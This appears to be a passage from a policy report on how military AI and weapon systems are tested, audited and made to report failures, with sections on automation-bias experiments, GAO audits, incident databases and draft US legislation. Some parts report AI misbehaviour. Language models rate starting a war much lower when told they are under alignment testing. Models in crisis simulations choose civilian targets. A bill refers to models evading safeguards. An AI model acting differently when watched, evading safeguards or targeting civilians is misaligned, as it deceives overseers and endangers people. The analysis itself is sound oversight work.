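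A buyer would want a dated record of the failure, with the version tested, a cause supported by data and the change made in response. Someone other than the maker should repeat the trial on the new version under the same conditions before the buyer commits to a large order. The buyer can make these records a condition of acceptance in the contract.

The number of repeat trials needed after a fix depends on how well engineers understand the cause of the failure. If a drone crashes on one flight in ten and nobody knows why, five flights without a crash after a software change are weak evidence that the change worked, because an unchanged drone would complete all five 59 per cent of the time. It takes 29 crash-free flights to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

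If engineers can trigger the crash at will, for example by jamming one radio frequency, a few flights with the old and new versions may be enough to show that the fix works. They should also rerun earlier tests, since a fix can cause new faults.

DOT&E describes one programme that came close to this standard, although it is a personnel system with no combat role. Testers found faults in the Army's new software for managing soldiers' records. In late 2024 and the first half of 2025, the Army's independent test command ran a separate trial to check the corrections. Users no longer needed most of the awkward workarounds, and the security faults were gone. Users still rated the software's ease of use as "marginal". The report gives the results of both trials, so readers can compare them.

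Buyers don't always wait for a good retest result before going ahead. The Navy's new infrared sensor for the F/A-18 fighter failed about once every four hours in its operational test in 2024. After two software updates, it failed once every 12 hours, still short of the required 40 hours between failures. If failures occur at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in a three-hour flight fell from 53 to 22 per cent, against 7 per cent for a sensor that met the requirement. The Navy approved full-rate production in June 2025 anyway, and DOT&E ended its oversight the next month. The sensor could detect realistic targets at useful ranges, so the Navy may have thought it worth having despite the failures.

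Money can also run out before the retest. The Navy released three software versions to correct problems found in tests of the F/A-18 and its electronic-warfare variant, the EA-18G. It completed the final separate trials for the F/A-18 but couldn't afford those for the EA-18G. DOT&E was still waiting for the data and couldn't judge how much the missing trials mattered.

If a correction will take years, a buyer can limit a system to the uses that have worked. The Army did this with a longer-range guided rocket after the component that makes the warhead burst above the ground set it off too early in tests. In January 2024, while the manufacturer redesigned that component, the Army approved one version of the rocket, but only for use in the mode that explodes on impact. The dedicated operational test of that mode, a month later, was a single mission with two rockets.

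## Experiments on operators and on models

A field trial tests the equipment, the software and the crew together, so a poor result can have several causes. In an experiment, researchers can change one thing at a time, such as whether advice comes from a machine or a person, and measure the effect. Experiments are less realistic, though, because participants sit safely at a screen and their mistakes don't kill anyone.

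### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) had about 9,000 adults in nine countries judge whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

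People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Participants who got every practice answer wrong changed their answer more than 25 per cent of the time, against 18 per cent for those with perfect practice scores. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate by only 1.7 percentage points on average.

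About half the advice was correct, so some participants who changed their answers to follow it were correcting a mistake, which isn't necessarily a sign of automation bias. The average practice score was only 2.65 out of 5, when guessing would have produced 2.5, and people who can barely do a task have little reason to prefer their own answer. The experiment therefore shows what makes untrained people defer to advice, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often a trained operator would accept a wrong classification.

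### The same task at West Point

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. It compared them with 702 people from the original 2022 survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. It measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

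When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3 per cent of cases and civilians in 18.2 per cent. These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI.

Cadets also responded to how well tested the adviser was said to be, whether it was an AI or a person. They changed their answer 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. Civilians hardly distinguished between the two (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, found a similar sensitivity among senior American officers surveyed in October 2023. Their average trust in imaginary AI systems, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.70 for the most precise and 0.59 for the moderately precise. Stated trust may not predict what an officer would do, however.

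The West Point researchers made the advice right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so the cadets were responding to a claim about testing, not to better performance. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is usually sensible, but an operator who relies on claims about testing will trust a badly tested system if its supplier exaggerates them.

Kahn and colleagues think military education and experience with AI may explain why cadets did better than civilians, but neither was assigned at random. The cadets also took the survey three years after the civilians, all attended one American academy, and did much better when practising the task, with 77 per cent of answers correct against the civilians' 52 per cent. The academy could test the explanation by giving half of its next class the AI training before the experiment and the other half afterwards.

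The 8.3 per cent figure counts only switches to a wrong answer. It leaves out cadets who had already made the same mistake before the AI confirmed it, so it doesn't mean that cadets caught nearly 92 per cent of the AI's errors. If cadets did as well in the easier rounds as in practice, about 23 per cent of their first answers would have been wrong. Adding the 8 per cent who switched suggests that roughly 30 per cent of the AI's errors went uncorrected, even though the cadets could see the aircraft for themselves.

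The study's figures for the opposite error, rejecting correct advice from an AI, are 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for civilians. They are shares of 516 and 1,592 rounds, about the total number of easier rounds with AI advice in each group, so they seem to include rounds in which people already had the right answer and kept it. Both figures are therefore probably too high.

### Soldiers deciding whether to fire

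For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real AI targeting aid and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, according to Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). The gap was widest for strikes with high collateral damage and disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

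This is evidence against the assumption that soldiers always defer to machines. But it shows only which source soldiers prefer. Soldiers who distrust software in general could still fail to notice a particular wrong target. More detail that makes people more willing to approve strikes helps only if the recommendations are sound.

According to press reports cited in the study, Israeli operators in Gaza approved some targets suggested by an AI system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) contrasted these reports with the study's finding and wondered whether participants had been more careful because they knew researchers were studying them. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong, so the contrast may be smaller than it looks.

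In an Australian experiment, AI made no detectable difference to officer cadets' decisions. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues gave 81 cadets control of a simulated remote weapon (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each cadet watched 12 clips of a stranger near friendly soldiers and decided whether to shoot. Some clips carried labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong.

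The cadets may have ignored the labels because they could see the stranger for themselves. Even a correct label reading "rifle" wasn't enough to justify firing, because the rules required cadets to identify hostile intent first, and their briefing warned that local civilians carried weapons.

The sample was also small. If the 972 decisions were split equally between correct labels, wrong labels and no labels, and cadets were right about 80 per cent of the time, the experiment could easily have missed a true effect of five percentage points.

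### Asking a language model the same question twice

Researchers can put one question to a language model many times, which they can't do with a person who remembers the first answer. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) covers five models, including GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When researchers repeated the same crisis, each model gave advice that differed in meaning, not just wording. GPT-4 was the least consistent. Developers have since replaced these models, so the results don't describe current ones. Inconsistent advice isn't always bad, because a crisis can have several reasonable responses. But a staff officer who asks only once won't know that a second answer might differ.

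*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) reports a more recent test of 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Grok 4.5. The prompt cast the model as a national leader and asked for its willingness to start a war, from 0 to 100. Chupilkin set each of five forecasts to high or low, which made 32 scenarios, and ran each scenario ten times per model. He then repeated all the runs with one sentence added at the start: "You are tested for alignment with human values."

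Adding this sentence reduced average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3. Willingness fell for all 20 models, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview it fell from 26.8 to almost zero. The sentence also changed how much each forecast affected the ratings. The table shows the effect of changing a forecast from low to high, measured in standard deviations of each model's ratings to adjust for the lower ratings in the second condition.

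| Forecast | Effect without the sentence | Effect with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Domestic support | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Civilian victims | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Military victims | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

High values for the first two forecasts made the models more willing to start a war, and high values for the other three made them less willing. The small rise for civilian victims could be due to chance. The models became more cautious mainly because success and domestic support had less effect on their decisions.

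A tester who tells a model that it is taking a safety test may therefore measure a more cautious system than the one a headquarters will use. Chupilkin doesn't claim that any model was being deceptive. He didn't test a neutral sentence for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the change came from mentioning testing and how much from mentioning human values. A rating based on five one-word forecasts is also very different from real staff work. Still, testers can guard against the problem with little extra work by running each scenario with and without such cues.

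### Choice of model, hardware and invented facts

Results can also depend heavily on which model a buyer chooses. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 crisis simulations with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. All three models chose civilian objects as targets, at rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. If each model was used in 30 simulations, the lowest and highest rates would represent 5 and 20 simulations, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of about 6 to 35 per cent and 47 to 83 per cent. The gap between them would then be too large to attribute to chance, although each rate is imprecise. Newer models may behave differently.

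*WARBENCH* (2026) tests nine models on 136 tactical scenarios from wars since 1945, and finds that field constraints, such as running on a small computer near the fighting, severely impair the models' decisions. A unit could therefore get worse advice than a test in a data centre would suggest. The models' training data may also include accounts of these wars, so a good score could partly reflect memorisation.

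According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the usual training objectives would produce some errors, including invented facts, even if the training data contained none. In one example, three popular models all gave the wrong title and year for a researcher's dissertation. In HalluLens, the general benchmark from 2025, models invented answers about things that didn't exist up to 94 per cent of the time, according to Kane and Chaudhry. So an analyst who asks about a military unit that doesn't exist may get a detailed description of it.

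A test closer to the false report on the Chinese ship would be to give current models a few hundred real cargo manifests, most of them harmless, and count how often the models report weapons components.

The US Department of Defense has tested chatbots for military medicine by red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. Humane Intelligence, a company that evaluates algorithms, ran the pilot with the Defense Health Agency, according to the Department of Defense's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* (2025). More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts compared how three language models summarised clinical notes and gave medical advice, according to DistilINFO's *Essential DoD GenAI Testing Breakthrough Revealed*.

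The participants identified more than 800 vulnerabilities, MeriTalk reported. This total is not an error rate, and red teams look for failures on purpose. The department announced the results on 2 January 2025, so they don't describe today's models. The questions may be more useful than the total. Fox reported in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* that the department planned to turn the work into repeatable test datasets. It could then put the same questions to every new model.

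### When a human reviewer catches the error

Reviewers are most likely to catch a machine's error when they have their own evidence. Participants had such evidence in the easier aircraft rounds and in the Australian clips. The Patriot crews of 2003 and the watch team on Gettysburg had much less, because they relied on symbols from the equipment that had misidentified the aircraft. The harder rounds, some of which hid a feature that participants needed, resemble those accidents more closely. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answer after AI advice 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds.

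Participants in the aircraft experiments also gave their own answer before they saw the advice, which probably made them more likely to stand by that answer. A Patriot operator, by contrast, saw the machine's classification first.

The AI in these experiments was wrong about half the time, which no armed force would accept from a real system. An earlier research review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate. The West Point survey also took a median of 12 minutes, too short to reproduce the long, uneventful watches that Hawley blamed for inattention among Patriot crews. Both differences suggest that real operators would miss more errors than the cadets did.

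The West Point design couldn't measure failures to act when a machine gives no warning. Such failures may have been part of the problem with Maven at Minab. Distrust of AI also can't protect people who don't know they are relying on it, such as the first readers of the false report on the Chinese ship.

A more realistic experiment would make errors rare, but it would need many more recommendations. If a system were wrong once in 200 recommendations, researchers would need about 12,000 to observe how crews handled 60 errors. Armed forces could collect this many during routine simulator training by inserting an occasional wrong classification and logging what the crew did next.

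## Audits, incident databases and duties to report failures

Simulator logs could show how often crews catch one system's errors. To compare many systems, someone has to ask the same questions about each, collect their failures in one place or require people to report them. In mid-2026, no US federal programme comprehensively monitored AI incidents, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from Wiley, a law firm with a government-contracts practice. Outsiders relied on government auditors and on databases compiled from news reports.

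### GAO's survey of ten AI use cases

For the October 2026 report that gave the figure of 378 AI use cases, GAO surveyed ten parts of DOD about one use case each. Bot Mutiny's blog post about the audit, *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), lists the ten as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, three defence agencies, and the commands for special operations and cyber warfare. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, and GAO's descriptions of the cases were current to March 2026, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

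GAO examined how far these organisations followed "Responsible AI", DOD's policy for making AI safe and trustworthy. A 2021 memo set out the policy's six tenets, which encourage practices such as verification and real-time monitoring but are not binding. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," said Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, in the NPR report *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (KJZZ, 2026).

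| Answer about the selected use case | Number out of ten |
|---|---|
| The office had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| The office had not identified such risks | 4 |
| Someone would continuously monitor the outputs after deployment | 7 |
| The official did not know whether anyone would | 3 |
| No requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets | 4 |

The six offices that had identified risks may be in a better position than the four that hadn't. An office that knows its drone detector struggles in snow can test it in snow or tell soldiers not to rely on it there. GAO's figures don't show whether the offices that found no risks have harmless systems or didn't look for risks.

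The three "don't know" answers are clearer evidence of a gap. An official who doesn't know whether anyone will monitor the outputs probably either lacks the maintenance plan that DOD's 2024 test manual requires or hasn't seen it. Czyz told NPR that some of the projects were in early stages, so their staff still had time to arrange monitoring.

Some offices also lacked the means to follow the policy. Bot Mutiny cites a Marine Corps respondent who wrote that DOD's Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified systems, and an Air Force respondent who complained that suppliers gave too little information about the data and algorithms in their proprietary models. A tester without that information can measure what the model does but has little basis for choosing which unusual conditions to try.

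### How far ten cases can represent 378

GAO cautioned that the ten cases can't show how common these answers are across the department. Even if the ten officials had been chosen at random and three didn't know about monitoring, the true share could be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, or about 25 to 247 of the 378 use cases. To estimate the share to within ten percentage points, GAO would need a random sample of about 77.

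GAO also selected the ten organisations instead of drawing use cases at random, and it counted each organisation once regardless of size. If the Army had 100 use cases and a small agency had four, their answers would count equally. If the organisations chose which case to discuss, they may have avoided their worst ones. DOD officials also told GAO that the total of 378 was probably too low and that they were seeking more information.

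Officials gave these answers in the summer of 2025, before the January 2026 AI strategy required the department to move faster. The answers are the officials' own accounts, and nobody has published logs from the ten systems that would show whether the promised monitoring takes place.

The survey shows that the problem exists in at least three programme offices, including some with enough staff to answer auditors' questions. That is a good enough reason to ask the other 368 who will monitor the outputs after fielding and what result would make them retest.

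### An oversight office with three people

DOD divides the work on Responsible AI between the CDAO, which issues guidance, and the services and agencies, which are supposed to apply it. A 2022 plan lists 64 "lines of effort" for both. EconoTimes reports that CDAO records from April 2026 showed 29 of them, or 45 per cent, as incomplete.

This percentage is a poor measure of progress because the lines of effort differ greatly in difficulty. According to GAO, one of the first that DOD completed was for each organisation to appoint or hire a lead for its Responsible AI work. Appointing someone takes much less work than building a tool that detects when a model's input data have changed, but each may count as one line.

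The CDAO's Responsible AI Division was meant to speed up AI adoption by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring. In 2023 DOD authorised ten posts for it, including one for an AI ethicist. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that DOD had filled three of them by February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while the CDAO restructured after its move to a new part of the department.

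A council that brings together Responsible AI staff from across DOD also stopped meeting from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials said they had other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. During the gap, Air Force officials setting up their own oversight struggled to find out what other organisations were doing, and Joint Staff officials struggled to coordinate work under the 2022 plan. Officials from four organisations said they had faced problems that collaboration could have helped with. Their statements are believable evidence of wasted effort, but no published account links the gap to a particular failure in use.

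GAO recommended that DOD write a charter for the council and deal with the division's staffing. DOD agreed to both by email. KJZZ reports that it had done neither by 22 October, but that was only eight days after GAO published the audit. Bot Mutiny reports a longer delay on GAO's earlier recommendations about AI collaboration and the AI workforce, which were still open in May 2026.

In January 2026, GAO reported that DOD was one of four agencies whose policies did not require staff to collect lessons from buying AI, such as which contract terms on testing or data rights had worked. An Air Force buyer might therefore sign a contract with the same terms as an Army one, even if the Army had learned a month earlier that the supplier had withheld its training data.

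### Test policy and the cuts at the test office

GAO's December 2025 report on weapons testing compared DOD's written rules with four practices of companies that quickly develop products combining hardware and software. These companies involve testers when they first plan a product, test it in short repeated cycles, and ask users for feedback throughout. They also give testers the digital tools the designers use, such as a digital twin (a virtual copy of the product).

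DOD's rules for urgent purchases and for software included some of these practices. Its rules for major programmes and the "middle tier" largely left them out, although those two pathways account for most spending on buying weapon systems. The services' own policies generally added nothing.

GAO looked mainly at binding policies and left out most guidance, which programmes are free to ignore. Advice that appears only in guidance, such as DOD's guidebook on the developmental testing of AI, therefore wouldn't have improved GAO's assessment. The auditors also visited three test organisations and read the documents of eight programmes. The audit is strong evidence of what DOD requires but weaker evidence of what its testers do, because a good test team can involve users early even when no rule requires it.

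GAO made 13 recommendations. DOD agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. GAO stood by all 13.

Programme offices and the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) disagree about why weapons are late. In June 2025 GAO found that 79 major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from 10 years for 82 programmes in 2019. Programme offices often attribute delays to problems discovered in testing, but GAO thinks the tests usually expose plans that were too optimistic from the start.

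In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, ordered the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) to cut its civilian staff and drop any work that was redundant or not required by law. He argued that this work slowed the delivery of weapons. The office then lost almost half of its authorised civilian posts. In November 2025 he issued a wider order to reduce test oversight and simplify test requirements. GAO's auditors did not assess that order because they had sent DOD their draft report months earlier.

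If GAO is right about the cause of the delays, less oversight will not make weapons ready sooner, and units will find some defects that would otherwise have been found at a test range. Supporters of the cuts can reply that the services run most tests themselves and that DOT&E must still approve the plans for major programmes. If two offices were reading the same report and reaching the same conclusion, removing one would save time and lose little.

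The cuts will make the public record harder to interpret, though nobody has published evidence that they caused a particular defect to be missed. Outsiders learned from DOT&E's annual report that the Navy had fielded the Triton surveillance aircraft without operational testing. Suppose the office watched 200 tests one year and found serious problems in 20. If it watches 100 the next year and finds problems at the same rate, it will report ten. A reader who compared only the number of problems would think that weapons had become twice as reliable.

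### How news reports become database entries

Public databases of AI failures cover more countries and companies than any auditor, but they draw mostly on journalism. Editors of the AI Incident Database review reports that people submit as links, and group those about the same event under one numbered incident. The OECD's monitor relies more on software. It collects news articles, and an AI system summarises each one and sorts it into categories, including "incident", "hazard" and, for background, "complementary information". The OECD warns users not to report the contents as its official view.

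The monitor's entry on Anduril, whose failures in trials an earlier section describes, shows how counting articles or entries can misstate the number of failures. The single entry combines at least five failures: the stalled boats, the fire, two drone crashes and the trouble in Ukraine. Of the first 31 articles it lists, 16 are in English, nine in Chinese and six in Korean, and most retell the same two reports.

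The software labelled 23 of the 31 articles as incidents, seven as hazards and one as complementary information, even though many of them retold the same events. The article labelled as complementary information describes Anduril showing its products to European forces and reports no failure.

The labels also depend on the assumption that AI was involved. The software's comments repeatedly treat the drones as AI systems because they fly autonomously, and therefore treat any crash as an AI malfunction. A drone that crashed because its wing broke would receive the same label. Someone would need the flight log or an engineer's account to establish whether a learned model contributed, and newspapers rarely have either. Human editors can make this mistake too, as the AI Incident Database did when it attributed the 2003 Patriot shootdown to a Navy "AI system".

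None of the 31 comments gives the number of flights, and without it even a complete list of crashes could rank companies in the wrong order. For example, a famous company might fly 5,000 times and crash ten drones, with reporters finding out about all ten, while an obscure company flies 200 times and crashes four, with reporters finding out about one. The database would show ten failures for the first company and one for the second, and a complete list would show ten and four, but the second company's drones crash ten times as often per flight.

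Secrecy adds another bias. The Navy's boat trial reached the monitor because journalists found out about it. If a classified system fails on a closed range, the failure will probably never appear in the database, so a long period without entries is not evidence that a weapon is reliable.

These databases are more useful for planning tests than for comparing suppliers. One true report is enough to suggest a test. For example, a tester who has never worked with drone boats could learn from the Anduril entry to cut the command link while other vessels are nearby, and to jam the drones' radio signals. Each entry would be more useful if it recorded whether AI involvement was established, alleged or assumed, and which original report each article came from.

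### The House proposal for an AI incident programme

In May 2026 a subcommittee of the House of Representatives proposed that DOD collect such reports itself. The proposal is section 1501 of the draft National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual defence policy bill. It would create a programme to "report, track, analyze, and remediate" AI incidents and vulnerabilities from development to operation, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*.

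Wiley describes the definitions in the draft. A "covered AI incident" is an event in which an AI system does one of the following:

- causes unintended harm, or could foreseeably cause it
- operates outside its approved guardrails
- materially degrades performance.

A "covered AI vulnerability" is an exploitable weakness or systemic issue that could materially affect a mission, compromise integrity, create safety risks or lead to unauthorised behaviour.

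The phrase "could foreseeably cause" covers near misses. The false report on the Chinese ship would qualify because it nearly led to a boarding, although nobody was hurt. A doubling of the drone detector's false alarms after an update would also qualify, if it counted as a material loss of performance.

Other cases in this report fit the programme less easily. If Maven passed on an outdated record about the school in Minab as designed, officials could argue that the data, not the AI system, caused the harm. Gettysburg's IFF faults would probably fall outside the programme because no published account connects them with AI. Watchkeeper's backup computer would probably fall outside it too, because it ran on fixed rules. A programme limited to AI would miss the kind of failure that is best documented so far, and units would have to decide what counts as AI before they knew where to send a report.

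Under the draft, the Secretary of Defense would name an official to run the programme. Service members, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors at any level could make protected disclosures, and DOD would have to protect any secret or commercially sensitive information in them. It isn't clear who, if anyone, would be required to report. If reporting is voluntary, the number of reports will depend on how safe people feel making them.

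The draft protects anyone who reports in good faith from adverse contract action "on the basis of that report alone". The word "alone" limits this protection. If the company behind the drone detector reported that its model misses drones against snow, DOD couldn't end the contract just because of the report, but it could confirm the defect in its own snow tests and end the contract for that reason. A buyer needs this freedom, since it can't be forced to keep a system that doesn't work. A company's lawyers may therefore still advise it to say nothing until it has a correction ready.

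Section 1513, a separate part of the draft, would require DOD to update its policies on AI that influences decisions to use force, including rules on auditability and on quickly revalidating systems. Auditability means that someone can later reconstruct what a system did. Without it, a unit could report that a target recommendation was wrong but couldn't show which model produced it.

The definitions above come from a draft of a bill that had not become law by 17 November. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. That version still contained an AI incident programme, according to MeriTalk, but MeriTalk's summary doesn't include the definitions, so their wording may have changed since May. In the Senate, a vote to begin debate had failed on 14 July. Negotiators later started work on a text that both chambers could accept, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers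 Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. On 17 November Congress still had to agree on that text and pass it, and the Democrats were about to take control of both chambers, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

### The Senate proposal for large AI suppliers

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a narrower duty in October 2026. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would apply to companies that have AI deals with DOD worth $100 million or more (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). DOD would have 180 days to write the regulations.

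These companies would have to tell DOD how they secure their models and who can access the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). They would also have to disclose break-ins, sabotage, and cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without instructions. At least every 90 days, they would certify that this information was still accurate and complete.

| | House draft, section 1501 | Banks–Gillibrand bill |
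|---|---|---|
| Who could or must report | Service members, DOD civilians, contractors and subcontractors at any level | Companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more |
| Main concern | Harm, loss of performance and unsafe behaviour | Theft, sabotage and other threats to security |
| Deadline | None in the published summaries | 72 hours for national security incidents, seven days for material vulnerabilities and worrying behaviour |
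| Regular update | None in the published summaries | Certification at least every 90 days |

The threshold would probably cover the largest suppliers of language models. In 2025 DOD announced contracts with four of them, each worth up to $200 million. But a company that had received only $60 million might argue that it was exempt, unless the regulations specified how to value a contract. A small firm selling the drone detector for $5 million would be exempt, although soldiers would depend on its model more directly than on most chatbots.

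A company has seven days to report a problem, counted from when it discovers that the problem is material, not from when it first notices it. If engineers see odd behaviour on 1 March and decide on 20 March that it is material, the report is due by 27 March. Some delay is reasonable because most odd behaviour turns out to be trivial, but the regulations could limit the delay by requiring companies to record both dates.

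A deadline also can't ensure that a warning is useful. The Patriot project office's warning before the Dhahran strike gave no limit on running time, and Watchkeeper's manufacturer told staff they could ignore fault code 644. In both cases the information reached the people who were supposed to analyse it, but they still needed to calculate a limit or test a combination of faults. Neither bill can ensure that engineers do this analysis well.

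Vincent quotes both of the bill's sponsors. Gillibrand said that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails", and Banks said he wanted to stop insider threats and foreign theft. The bill was still a proposal in October. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

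Civil aviation has had fifty years to work out how to get people to report their own mistakes. On 1 December 1974 a TWA crew descended too early on the approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly done the same there. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, and NASA started the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. Its analysts remove identifying details and then put reports into a database that anyone can search. The FAA may not use a report against the person who wrote it unless it concerns a crime or an accident. It also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person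 reported it within ten days.

The House draft gives contractors less protection than the aviation system gives pilots. A contractor would report to its own customer, who decides on the next contract, while a pilot reports to an agency that has no power over pilots' licences. The aviation system also protects individuals, and a company has more to lose than a pilot because a single admitted defect can affect every unit it has sold.

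DOD could also have reports sent to a separate recipient, such as a research centre with no role in buying. Anonymity would be harder to copy. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of airliner, but if only one company makes a drone detector with a camera on a mast, readers could identify that company even with its name deleted from the report. Classified details would also keep many reports out of a public database, though DOD could circulate them on its own secure networks.

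Even the aviation system doesn't give failure rates, because reporting is voluntary. NASA cautions users that the number of reports doesn't show how often a problem occurs. The system's strength is finding hazards that nobody had thought to look for, and a single detailed report can be enough for that.

### What contractors object to

Wiley calls the definitions in the House draft "incredibly broad" and points out that the draft doesn't define the harms it covers. The firm expects extra compliance work to slow the adoption of AI and thinks companies may hesitate to show DOD unfinished models if they then have to report every weakness. It also warns contractors that the protection for good-faith reports may be weaker than they hope.

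The objection about unfinished models is partly right. A developer might run the drone detector on 10,000 recorded images every night and find 500 misses. Developers use these misses to improve the model, and having to report them would make the important reports harder to find. The duty could instead start when the developer releases a version for a government trial or for use by a unit. Developers would keep their own records of earlier failures, and testers could ask to see them.

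The warning that companies would withhold models is a prediction from a firm whose clients would bear the cost. DOD can also make access a condition of payment, which makes it harder for suppliers to withhold them. The broad definitions also serve a purpose, because a narrow list written in 2026 would probably omit new kinds of failure that appear in 2028.

Too many reports would also be a problem for DOD. If each of the 378 use cases produced two reports a week, the total would be about 39,000 a year. The Responsible AI Division now has three staff, who would each have to read about 50 reports every working day. DOD would then use a language model to sort the reports, and would need to check how many serious ones the model misclassified.

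### When a supplier writes the report

The first detailed account of an AI failure often comes from the company that made the system, because it holds the logs. General Atomics' short explanation of its YFQ-42A crash is a similar example from the defence industry.

In August 2026, OpenAI published a report on a civilian incident involving its AI agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study AI risks, published their own reports on the incident the same day. The case matters to defence buyers because OpenAI was one of eight companies that had agreed in May to put their AI on DOD's classified networks.

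Readers can compare the supplier's account with the outside reviewers' report and look for facts that appear in only one. Agreement between the two is stronger evidence if the reviewers worked from the raw logs, because a report based on the supplier's summary can repeat its errors. Reviewers should therefore state which records they asked for, which they received and who could change their text before publication.

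Military secrecy makes independent investigation harder but doesn't rule it out, since DOD could give cleared investigators the logs and publish a shorter version of their findings. The Banks–Gillibrand bill, as Vincent describes it, would require the supplier to give DOD its account of a failure within days and certify it. DOD would still have to find someone other than the supplier to check that account.

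## How findings enter requirements, contracts and decisions to field

A finding changes a purchase only when someone turns it into terms that a supplier must meet. A recommendation that a drone detector should "cope better with gulls" can't be enforced, because it doesn't specify how many false alarms are acceptable, in what conditions, or how many more missed drones the buyer would accept to reduce them. Goussac and Boulanin want armed forces to write explicit, testable requirements before they invite bids, since safeguards are hard to add later.

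### From a finding to an accepted system

At the imaginary airfield described earlier, crews stopped checking alarms because gulls caused nearly all of them, and false alarms had doubled after an update. Goussac and Boulanin want buyers to consider, before they order a better model, whether something without AI would do the job. For example, a thermal sight that turns towards each alarm might cut a three-minute check to ten seconds, so checking all 41 alarms would take about seven minutes instead of two hours.

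If the buyer still wants a better model, the requirement might allow at most five false alarms in a twelve-hour night with 200 gulls in view. It also needs a minimum detection rate, such as 95 per cent of drones within 800 metres, because a detector that never sounded would meet the false-alarm limit.

Officials could compare bids by running every company's model on recordings that none of the companies has seen. Goussac and Boulanin argue that a state must be able to test suppliers' claims, through its own experts or trusted outsiders. Britain began a pilot of this kind, the AI Model Arena, with the company Advai in November 2025. According to CSIS, the arena tests models against varied and hostile inputs, but it is not permanent and has no set process for passing its results to the people who monitor a system after delivery. A unit that noticed more false alarms might therefore have no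 baseline to compare them with.

The acceptance test repeats the measurements on the delivered version, with ordinary soldiers operating it. The assurance case then uses the results to support a claim, for example that the detector is acceptable for guarding a particular airfield at night. If nobody has tested the detector in fog, the approval should exclude use in fog, and the unit needs another way to watch the fence on foggy nights.

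Once the detector is in service, the unit counts false alarms. The contract could require an investigation if there are more than ten on any three nights in a week, and name the officer who must order it.

### Rights to data, logs and updates

The buyer can do little of this without records that the supplier holds. JSP 936, the British directive on AI described in the first section, tells officials to consider lifetime access to data, algorithms and models when they write contracts. But Britain's standard contract conditions on technical data assume patents, designs and documents, CSIS found, and don't cover training data or model weights. CSIS recommends new standard terms, and several of them would help after a failure:

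| Contract term | What it would allow at the airfield |
|---|---|
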